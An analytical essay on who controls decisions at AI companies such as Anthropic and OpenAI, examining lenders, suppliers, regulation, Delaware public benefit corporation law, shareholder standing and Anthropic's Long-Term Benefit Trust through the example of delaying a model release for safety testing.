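A lender has no vote but normally requires payments on fixed dates, and often limits further borrowing or requires the company to hold a minimum amount of cash. If the company breaks the terms, the lender may be able to demand the whole loan back at once. Hart and Zingales mention that a founder who wants future managers to pursue profit could give the company a lot of debt. Anthropic's computing contracts have a similar effect, because many of the bills are due whether or not a new model is on sale.

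A cloud supplier can raise its prices when a contract ends, or offer its scarce chips to another company. It may also control access to customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and that a handful of suppliers provided most of its computing. Google is a supplier, a shareholder, a route to customers and a competitor. Investors can also withhold money until the company makes progress. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, but part of that depends on milestones.

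Rivals can also have power over the company. Anthropic rents computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business competes with it. Citing SpaceX's prospectus, capefearadvisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can cancel. The notice period is 90 days, about as long as the extra testing the researchers want. A rival with no contract can still put pressure on Anthropic by releasing a better model first.

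Directors deciding whether to delay a release by three months will already know what they owe and to whom, so none of these companies has to ask for an unsafe release.

Investors have also received far more information than the public about what might go wrong. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus to cover them.

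### Etsy after its listing

Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, went public in April 2015 with a strong social reputation. Its main safeguard was a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses how companies treat workers, communities and the environment. Etsy's directors also served staggered terms, which made it harder to replace the whole board at once. But Etsy was an ordinary corporation whose charter included no public benefit.

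Etsy's share price fell a long way after the first day of trading, and its costs were high. In May 2017 a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares publicly criticised the company's spending. Private equity investors had also been buying shares. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its own members, Josh Silverman, and within about two months the company had announced that it would cut more than a fifth of its staff. B Lab required companies like Etsy to become benefit corporations to keep their certificates. Etsy decided not to and gave up its certificate at the end of the year.

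No buyer took over Etsy, and the hedge fund did not have to win a vote. This fits Hart and Zingales's warning that directors may drift because of what they think shareholders require. However, Etsy had been spending heavily for weak results, and its share price more than tripled over the next two years. It later paid to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries, so it did not abandon every social aim. The certificate failed as a safeguard because Etsy could give it up whenever it became inconvenient.

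### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever and Magnum

Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company, had much stronger protection. Some of its shares carried ten votes each, and its charitable foundation held special shares that gave it a say over a merger. The directors nevertheless sold the company to Unilever in 2000 for about $326 million, roughly twice the value of its shares before the bidding began. Antony Page and Robert Katz, two law professors who studied the sale, argued that the defences were strong enough for the company to stay independent, contrary to the common view that the law forced the directors to accept. If they are right, the directors had adequate safeguards but did not use them.

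As a new safeguard, the sale agreement set up an independent board, which largely chose its own members, to protect the social mission and the brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. This arrangement worked fairly well for about twenty years. Ben & Jerry's kept campaigning on subjects such as climate change and criminal justice, often more bluntly than its owner would have.

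The arrangement broke down over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever sold the Israeli side of the business to a local licensee in 2022, and sales there continued. The independent board sued, failed to get a court order stopping the deal, and then settled. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied.

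In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new public company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited members of Ben & Jerry's independent board to nine years of service, so the chair and other long-serving members had to leave. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield had already resigned in September, saying that the company had lost its independence.

The agreement gave the independent board a say and the right to sue, but Unilever kept control of the budget and the choice of chief executive. The board's powers were enough while the campaigns cost Unilever little, but not once they threatened its business in a whole country.

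### When profit can pay for a mission

Supporters of charters can reply that a profitable company can better afford a mission. It can turn away a customer, refuse an investor's terms, or wait three months. Novo Nordisk's foundation was able to resist a merger in difficult years partly because the company could fund its own research. Etsy might have kept its certificate if its early results had been better.

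*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $131 billion even before its public offering and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Suppose the three months of testing cost it a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion. That is only about 1.3% of the $131 billion, but it is more than Anthropic's entire second-quarter profit of $974 million, and in the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Whether the delay looks expensive to directors depends on whether they think of the cash as available or as already promised to suppliers.

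The reply therefore holds when a company has money left after meeting its commitments and the people in control want to spend it on the mission. Profit can protect them from lenders and impatient shareholders, but it cannot make them want to do the testing. Profit also helps less when the main drawback of testing is losing customers to a rival, since the company may owe its profit to being ahead.

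Anthropic's seven founders also plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company is putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. That fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching contributions could together provide $156 billion for charity. Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants, these gifts could do a lot of good without affecting the three months of testing, and they would be worth more if the share price rose.

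## The case that public goals need a public authority

People who trust charters and people who expect profit to prevail disagree about which private group will direct an AI company. A third view is that no private group has the right to decide what benefits humanity, however sincere its members are. A company cannot give itself a public mandate, so if three more months of testing are in the public interest, the public should be able to require them.

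### How a public agency gets its mandate

Moore and Khagram describe two differences between agencies and firms that help explain this view. One is where their money comes from. A firm may start with investors' money, but it lasts only if customers, each deciding separately, buy what it makes. An agency's money comes from a collective decision by citizens and their representatives to pay taxes for some result, such as a cleaner environment or a trip to the moon. Moore and Khagram call these people "upstream" customers because the agency has to persuade them before it produces anything. They are often its only source of funds.

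The other difference is that a public manager's overseers demand more information than shareholders do and want a wider range of things. In a welfare programme, some want low administrative costs, and others want to be sure that nobody receives money they aren't entitled to. Others care most about claimants' dignity, or about getting them into work. Moore and Khagram compare managing amid this disagreement to facing a hostile takeover every day.

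A taxpayer who dislikes the library's after-school programme can go to the Town Meeting and vote against it. Answering to such voters is exhausting for managers, but it is also how they get a mandate. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government's *Public admin explainer* (2017) adds that public value is more than the sum of what individuals want, because people change their priorities when they hear other people's. It also summarises the strategic triangle's question about legitimacy and support as "May I do it?", which a manager needs somebody else to answer.

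When an AI company's charter names humanity as its beneficiary, it is hard to say who could authorize the company on humanity's behalf. ANZSOG's *Where to for public value?* (2021) counts lawmakers, regulators, clients, interest groups and the public as possible members of an authorizing environment. An AI company deals with all of these, but few of them can act for humanity as a whole. Customers pay for help with their work, and their payments don't measure how much risk other people should bear. Investors supervise the company mainly to protect their money. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to serve the public, but the public did not choose them. State attorneys general have some powers over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it.

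Humanity also has no equivalent of a Town Meeting where it could withdraw its permission. Elected governments come closest, at least for their own citizens, so people who think public goals need a public authority usually want legislation.

### Rhodes and Wanna's objection to Moore

Similar doubts arose about Moore's theory even when the managers worked for the state. *The Limits to Public Value* (Rhodes and Wanna, 2007) questioned whether it suited Westminster systems such as Britain's and Australia's, where ministers run departments with a disciplined party behind them. Rhodes and Wanna thought Moore played down party politics and treated public servants as "Platonic guardians", after the rulers in Plato's *Republic* who govern because they know what is good. An official who decides what the public needs and then looks for support is doing a minister's job without having been elected.

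John Alford, an Australian scholar of public management, replied in 2008 that Rhodes and Wanna had misread Moore. Political authorization is one of the three tests in Moore's strategic triangle, so a manager who cannot get it does not have a workable strategy. Alford also thought that the sharp line they drew between politics and administration did not match how governments work. Ministers' instructions are seldom complete, and officials have to interpret them.

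Alford seems right about Moore, who wanted the librarian to go to the Town Meeting. In his 1990 draft, Moore also wrote that the most common and acceptable way for a public manager to help define public value was to advise, when asked, on whether a policy would work. ANZSOG reports that critics still think public value theory gives managers too political a role.

But Alford's reply holds only if an elected politician can overrule the manager. A minister can stop an official's plan, and a parliament can refuse to fund it. The directors of an AI company are much closer to Platonic guardians than Moore's librarian was, because they can act on their own view of what benefits humanity, and no elected politician can stop them unless a law covers the case.

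Moore's later view that private groups may use their own assets as they see fit gives the directors a partial defence. It covers the money a company spends on testing. But a company that releases a risky model also makes a decision about the safety of people outside it, and that safety is not the company's asset.

### Friedman's unelected civil servants

Milton Friedman reached a similar conclusion from very different politics. Hart and Zingales took up his claim that executives should run a company as its owners wish, but *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman 1970) also makes an argument about democracy. Suppose an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. The money comes from shareholders if profits fall, from customers if prices rise, or from employees if wages fall. The executive has in effect taxed them and decided how to spend the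 money.

Democracies have elaborate rules for taxing and spending. They divide the work among legislatures, governments and courts so that taxes roughly follow what the public wants. A company executive who pursues public goals does all of this work alone, guided only by what Friedman called "general exhortations from on high". He concluded that such an executive had become a civil servant and should be chosen through politics.

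He also doubted that executives would know what to do. Someone can run a company well without being an expert on inflation or knowing how much of the burden of fighting it the company should bear. AI developers can answer part of this objection, because they know their own models better than almost anyone. But an engineer who can estimate how much a model would help a hacker has no special knowledge of how much of that danger the public should accept in return for faster medical research.

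Friedman's argument is weak against a public benefit corporation that delays a release. He accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. People who buy shares in Anthropic can read its charter first, so if three months of testing cost the company $1.7 billion, as in the earlier example, its shareholders had fair warning that they might have to pay.

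The argument is much stronger against a company that goes ahead with a risky release. Suppose the directors sincerely believe their model will speed up the search for new drugs, and they release it despite a small chance of a very serious accident. Many of the people who would suffer in that accident own no shares and have never used the product. Friedman was writing about money, but his complaint about taxation without representation applies even better to these people than to shareholders, who can at least sell their shares. A charter commitment to benefit humanity may make matters worse by giving the directors a noble reason to take the risk.

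Friedman would not have welcomed more regulation. He warned that executives who talked about social responsibility would eventually bring on "the iron fist of Government bureaucrats". People who want a public authority over AI agree with him that executives should not make public policy, but they think a public body must make it.

### Directors who answer to everyone

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, said companies should deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The Council of Institutional Investors (2019), which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected the same day: "Accountability to everyone means accountability to no one." According to Quartz, the council added that defining society's goals was government's job.

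Investors have an obvious interest in arguing that public goals need a public authority, but the fuller argument comes from Bebchuk and Tallarita, two Harvard legal scholars who say they want stronger laws to protect employees, customers and the environment. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), they point out that asking directors to serve these groups gives the groups no vote or right to sue, but does give directors a new answer to shareholders who complain. Directors may use this added freedom to help the public, keep their jobs or avoid difficult decisions.

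Their best evidence comes from American states that let directors consider employees and other groups when deciding whether to sell a company. With Kobi Kastiel, they studied sales of sizeable public companies to private equity firms in those states from 2000 to 2019. Directors negotiated good prices for shareholders, and often payments or continued jobs for the companies' leaders, but almost never any limit on the buyer's freedom to dismiss staff. A few buyers promised to keep a headquarters in place or continue local giving, but the promises were vague and the intended beneficiaries could not enforce them.

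These results suggest that permission to consider the public changes little by itself. They apply less directly to Anthropic, because the directors in the study owed their positions to shareholders, and the state laws allowed but did not require them to consider others.

Bebchuk and Tallarita thought that weakening shareholders' power over directors would make things worse, because directors would become less accountable to shareholders but no more accountable to the public. They also considered letting other groups elect directors, but customers and suppliers are scattered and constantly changing, and it is unclear who would elect a director to represent society's interest in slowing climate change. An election on behalf of humanity would be even harder, and Anthropic's trust does not attempt one.

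Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that expecting companies to behave well delays effective laws. An environmental group can spend its money on persuading executives or legislators. If it expects executives to act by themselves, it will spend more on persuading them, and its donors may decide that the problem no longer needs their support. Officials also get an excuse to wait. Five big American environmental organisations had combined annual budgets of more than $500 million, so the sums are large enough to matter. But Bebchuk and Tallarita do not measure how much companies' promises have delayed legislation.

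Some corporate advisers seemed to want fewer laws. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that works for company boards, argued in its memo *Stakeholder Corporate Governance* (2019) that leaving the protection of stakeholders to government regulation would be a serious mistake and would lead to "state corporatism or socialism". Friedman had warned of a similar result if that protection were left to companies.

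### What a public mandate would contain

Moore and Khagram distinguish two types of law that constrain companies. Procedural rules give certain people rights they can use against a company but do not fix the outcome. Labour law, for example, lets workers bargain together but does not set their wages. Substantive rules require a particular result, such as testing a product for safety before selling it. A public mandate for AI would probably need both, because someone outside the company has to find out what its researchers know, and an official needs the power to stop a release.

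So far, governments have done more to get information from AI developers than to stop them from releasing models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power, as would the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

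| | What a developer must do | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's act | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn |
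| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Take part in a federal testing programme before release | Seek penalties of at least $1 million a day |

In California, a company that skipped the three months of testing would break the law if its own framework required the testing. But the company writes the framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company like Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

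The European rules could lead directors who cared only about money to choose the testing, if they reasonably feared that officials would act. At Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $68 billion in that quarter, a fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, more than the $1.7 billion cost of delay in the earlier example. The company could also lose European sales if officials had the model withdrawn.

A law can also help a company that already wants to be careful. If its rivals must do the same tests, it has less reason to fear losing customers to them while it tests. Moore and Khagram add that government can limit what the public expects of a company. Once legislators have settled what a business owes to others, the business can say it has met its obligations and no longer has to judge every demand itself.

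These laws deal with specified dangers, which legislators can describe and courts can recognise. None of them requires a company to benefit humanity. The company would still decide whether to keep a promise to cure diseases or share the wealth that AI creates, so even a strong public mandate would cover much less than the charters do.

### Whether a charter can serve until the law arrives

Defenders of charters can reply that law is slow, as Anthropic's founders argued, that it stops at borders, and that companies lobby against it.

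The EU's AI Act shows how slowly regulation can move. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added such rules before adopting the act in 2024. Developers' duties under those rules began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later, more than five years after the proposal. Laws can also go out of date. California identifies the models it covers partly by the computing power used to train them, so a developer that learned to build a dangerous model with less could avoid the rules.

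The point about borders is weaker. The European Union can regulate an American company that sells there, but not a developer that sells only elsewhere. A charter reaches less far, because it binds only one company.

Lobbying is an obstacle to regulation. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that several developers, including OpenAI, had opposed. Bebchuk and Tallarita find it ironic when people cite lobbying as a reason to trust companies, because executives who fight laws that would reduce their profits are unlikely to give up those profits voluntarily. Someone able to change executives' minds could first persuade them to stop lobbying against such laws.

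This suggests that a company with a public-benefit charter can fairly be judged by whether it supports laws that would bind it. The record is mixed. OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and then endorsed the milder act of 2025, which required relatively little change from Anthropic because it was already publishing a safety framework.

Friedman rejected the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for the political process. He thought that people who said this had failed to persuade a majority and wanted to get their way without one. He wrote that it may be hard for good people to do good in a free society, but that this is a small drawback when it is also hard for evil people to do evil. This is a good answer to an executive who wants to override a decision that voters have made, but it is less convincing when legislators have not yet considered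 the question, as often happens with a new AI model.

Until a regulator exists, the company's directors have to decide whether to release the model today or wait three months. Either choice affects other people's safety, and a charter at least allows the directors to take those people into account.

But the case for letting unelected directors decide is stronger when they want to delay a model than when they want to release it. A legislature can still allow the model after a three-month delay, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a release, especially if the developer has published the model for anyone to copy. Delay can also harm outsiders, such as patients waiting for a treatment, but the public can usually decide to end it.

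A charter used in this way need not delay legislation. Some developers had begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's act made this a legal duty. Legislators could do the same with testing before release. Bebchuk and Tallarita's warning would apply if a company cited its charter as a reason not to require such testing by law.

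## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

American law still leaves decisions like the three months of testing mostly to a company's directors. Courts have seldom forced directors to choose whatever makes the most money, even though many people believe they must and courts have said something close to that for over a century.

### Dodge v. Ford and the business judgment rule

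People usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, which Michigan's Supreme Court decided in 1919. Ford Motor Company was extremely profitable, but Henry Ford, who owned 58% of it, stopped its special dividends. He wanted to build a huge new plant and had cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said publicly that he hoped to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industry as widely as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the shares, sued. They also had their own car company, so Ford may also have wanted to stop funding a competitor.

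The court ordered Ford's company to pay about $19 million in dividends. It said that directors must run a business corporation "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and could not make helping other people its main purpose. But it refused to stop the new plant, saying that "the judges are not business experts". Ford would probably have done better if he had simply said that lower prices would sell more cars.

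Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's rule for ordinary companies sounds just as strict. Cook (2026), a judge of the state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, restated the rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, quoting an earlier ruling that stockholders' best interest "must always, within legal limits, be the end". Directors may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end.

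In practice, judges apply only light scrutiny to whether directors have followed this rule. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not overturn a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and acted in good faith. Carelessness matters only if it is gross negligence, which Cook describes as similar to recklessness. The court does not consider whether another choice would have made more money.

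A 1968 case shows how much discretion courts can give directors. Philip Wrigley, the president of the Chicago Cubs, would not install lights for night games, although other teams had them and the Cubs were losing money. A shareholder sued, claiming that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood, and about baseball as a daytime sport, than about profit. An Illinois court dismissed the suit, partly because a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually hurt the club.

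Directors of an ordinary AI company could defend three months of testing in the same way, by saying that spending $1.7 billion to make a serious accident less likely was in shareholders' long-term interest. They would be in difficulty only if they approved the delay while admitting that it would cost shareholders money even in the long run.

This is why Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, considers the fear of shareholder lawsuits largely overstated. He adds that start-ups can get investors to promise not to sue, and that Silicon Valley investors avoid suing to protect their reputations. These reasons are weaker for Anthropic now that anybody can buy its shares, but the business judgment rule applies to listed companies too.

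### Where an ordinary company's freedom narrows

Directors take a greater risk when they use their powers against a shareholder and openly say they are protecting something other than the company's value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay owned about 28% of Craigslist, a site where most advertisements were free. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned the rest and controlled the board. After eBay launched a competing site, they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They said they wanted to preserve Craigslist's culture of community service even after their deaths.

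The Court of Chancery struck down the poison pill. It held that Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit company and so had to promote its value for the benefit of all its stockholders, including eBay. They could still run most advertisements for free, but they could not use the company's powers against eBay merely to protect Craigslist's culture.

Directors have the least freedom when they sell control of the company. In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's directors favoured a bid from the investment firm Forstmann Little over a hostile bid from Pantry Pride. Forstmann had promised to protect Revlon's noteholders by supporting the value of their notes. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that once the company was clearly for sale, the directors had to act as auctioneers and get the best price for shareholders.

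Suppose two buyers bid for an AI company that is an ordinary corporation. A careful buyer offers $100 billion, and one with a poor safety record offers $110 billion. If both offers are equally certain to go through, the directors cannot choose the lower one on the grounds that it would be safer for the public.

They may be able to refuse both. In 1989 Delaware's Supreme Court let the directors of Time, the magazine publisher, reject Paramount's offer of $200 a share and go ahead with their plan to buy Warner. The directors did so partly to protect the independence of Time's journalism. The ruling supports Page and Katz's view that the law did not force the directors of Ben & Jerry's to sell to Unilever.

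The duty to accept a high price is therefore easy to exaggerate. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own it. Many directors and their lawyers probably saw it that way. But after the Time case, Twitter's directors would have had at least an argument for staying independent.

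A 2025 change to Delaware law may also protect sales of ordinary companies from challenges based on *Revlon* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The protection generally applies only if directors with no personal interest in the deal approved it in good faith and without gross negligence.

### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

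Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The current rules, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, require the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. But they define a benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The benefit can be artistic, religious, medical or technological, among other things.

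Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, gave the company's purpose as developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). The charter now refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Either version would allow the company to test a model for three more months or to release it early because it might speed up medical research.

Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people a company affects and the benefit named in its charter, but it does not say which should come first. If the testing would cost $1.7 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident, directors could reasonably approve or reject it. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) points out that a board may even choose profit over purpose.

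The same section strongly protects directors by treating them as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore vote to release a model early and still count as disinterested.

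Directors also face little personal risk if they fail to balance competing interests at all. Unless they have a conflict of interest, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company exempt directors from damages and pay their legal costs. A company can set a stricter standard in its charter.

Finally, under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Members of the public therefore have no right to enforce Anthropic's charter, although its stated beneficiary is humanity. For example, a patient whose hospital records leak after a cyberattack might sue the company under other laws, such as negligence law, but could not sue the directors for failing to balance the patient's interests against profit.

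A company can also give up its public benefit. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of shareholders to approve this, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). A charter can still require a higher vote, and if a company has several classes of shares, it matters which classes must agree.

### The first ruling on these duties

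For 13 years, there was almost no case law on these rules. In *Drakes Landing* (July 2026), Cook became the first judge to rule on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe when they sell control.

MPower Financing lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. Early in 2025 it was about to breach a loan condition that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two funds that had lent MPower nearly $109 million and owned about 25% of its shares offered it new money. In return, they wanted the right to convert their old loans into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, whereas investors had paid $15.50 in 2021.

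MPower's board formed a committee of three independent directors, who hired advisers and looked for a better offer. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected to the deal and asked for a vote, which the chief executive and a company lawyer had also recommended. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and holders of nearly 30% of the shares sued.

Cook dismissed the case. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have *Revlon*'s duty to get the highest price, because that duty would conflict with their duty to balance. This is probably the biggest legal difference between the two kinds of company. In the earlier example, the directors could sell to the careful buyer for $100 billion and say openly that they did it for public safety.

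The shareholders lost mainly because their complaint did not dispute the committee's independence and criticised only its search for a better deal, which concerns just one of the three interests. Gibson Dunn reads the ruling as suggesting that shareholders must show that directors failed to inform themselves about any of the three. If later judges agree, directors who studied the price carefully but ignored the public might still be safe.

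The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the law helps the public. The court protected directors who had given control to lenders, and it did not require the directors to show that the deal was good for students. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco see the decision as confirming that directors of public benefit corporations have a different purpose and should enjoy significant protection. Simmerman also worked on the design of Anthropic's trust.

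Other lawyers have warned against reading too much into the case. Cook decided it before hearing any evidence, and a higher court could disagree with him. He also left open whether judges should examine a sale of control more closely by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. He called this "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and thought MPower's committee would almost certainly have passed it.

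### Who can sue Anthropic or OpenAI

In an ordinary company, courts readily allow shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook's *The Basics* explains, and a single share is usually enough. But under Section 367, shareholders who sue over how directors balance competing interests must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

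Anthropic's listing greatly lowered the shareholding needed to meet this test. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), so 2% would have been about $30 billion. The $2 million limit applies instead, which is just under 24,097 shares at the offer price. Six months earlier, when Anthropic was still private and valued at $965 billion, shareholders would have needed the full 2%.

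| | Smallest stake that allows a suit | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in May 2026, before its listing | 2% of shares | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at the offer price of $83 | 24,097 shares | $2 million |
| Anthropic at its first trading price, 34% higher | 17,983 shares | $2 million |
| OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion | 2% of shares | $17 billion |

Shareholders can combine their holdings to sue. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough. A campaign group with $2 million could also buy enough shares, and some of the researchers who want the three months of testing may already own that many. A member of the public with no shares cannot sue, even if a release harms them.

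Delaware generally bars shareholders from suing on the company's behalf over a decision made before they bought their shares. Shareholders must also ask the board to act first or show why asking would be pointless. They must then overcome the protection for directors in section 365, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the $2 million threshold.

At OpenAI, which is still private, very few people could sue. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI Group PBC and that employees and other investors own 47%. That leaves about 26% for the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft and the Foundation can each meet the 2% ownership threshold alone, but most employees would have to join with many others.

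A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

The public therefore depends on shareholders to enforce its interests. Some shareholders may care about safety as much as anyone, as Hart and Zingales would expect. But they may have more to gain financially from suing for higher profit than for more testing, since winning a suit for testing could make their own shares worth less.

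### Nonprofits and the attorney general

A nonprofit's directors have a narrower job, because they must use its money and property for its stated purpose. They cannot pay profits to owners, since a nonprofit has no owners. OpenAI's founders accepted these limits in 2015, when they wrote a charter that irrevocably dedicated the organization's property to its mission.

State attorneys general enforce these duties. Donors and beneficiaries generally cannot, according to Latsonas. Voters elect the attorneys general of Delaware and California, which gives the public an indirect way to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. But an attorney general has many other responsibilities and can choose not to act.

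Latsonas also thinks that Delaware's attorney general could sue if OpenAI's public benefit corporation abandoned its purpose. Section 367 makes this doubtful because it covers any action to enforce the balancing duty and has no exception for public officials, so an attorney general with no shares seems to be excluded. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but revocation would be a drastic way to make a company do three months of testing.

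The attorneys general can also influence the company through the OpenAI Foundation, which they can supervise as a nonprofit and which can appoint and remove the company's directors. Dorff and Whitmer feared in June 2025 that this would not be enough, because the attorneys general might end up supervising a body that lacked the power to carry out their wishes. Both had signed an open letter against OpenAI's plans, and they wrote before the company settled the final terms.

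The terms that the attorneys general of both states negotiated before OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 address part of that concern. The mission is supposed to come first in decisions about safety and security. Those decisions would probably include a dispute over testing, so OpenAI's directors may have less legal freedom than Anthropic's to skip the three months of testing. In other decisions, such as what to charge customers, OpenAI's directors can balance the mission against profit.

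### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors, made the best-known attempt to enforce its original purpose. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its commitment to remain a nonprofit, and asked the court to remove Sam Altman and undo the change to a for-profit business. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge then dismissed the case. A claim filed after the legal deadline fails even if it is otherwise sound, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors or whether its leaders had betrayed its mission. It also did not test the duty to balance in section 365, because Musk was suing over what he had been promised as a donor to a nonprofit.

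Deadlines for suing are especially a problem when a company changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk first sued in 2024. Someone who objects to the first small step may have little harm to show, but by the time the mission has clearly changed, the deadline may have passed.

Musk also owned a competing AI company, much as the Dodge brothers had their own car company and eBay had its own classified advertising business. People with the money and will to fight a long case about a company's purpose often have a business reason to do so. A court can still reach the right answer, but the public is relying on a competitor to bring the case.

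The law therefore allows Anthropic's directors to pursue public benefit but does not force them to pursue either that benefit or profit. If they studied the risks and had no disqualifying conflict of interest, they would probably win in court whether they approved the three months of testing or released the model the next day. They could give public safety as their reason for waiting, without having to claim that waiting would be profitable. But a shareholder who wanted them to wait would have almost no chance of forcing them to, and the people most at risk from the model could not bring such a case.

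## Who controls the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI

The law would let directors either approve or refuse the three months of testing, so the decision depends heavily on who the directors are and who can replace them. At Anthropic, a trust and the seven founders share the power to choose directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses them, but almost the same people run the nonprofit and the company.

### How the trust gained four of Anthropic's seven seats

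Anthropic's board had five seats when the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust received a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let it elect one director. According to Morley and colleagues, that number would rise to two and then three, a majority of the board, as time passed or the company raised enough money.

Critics doubted that the trust could use this power against investors. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust, on terms Anthropic had not made clear. It argued that the company had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

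The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust has room for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

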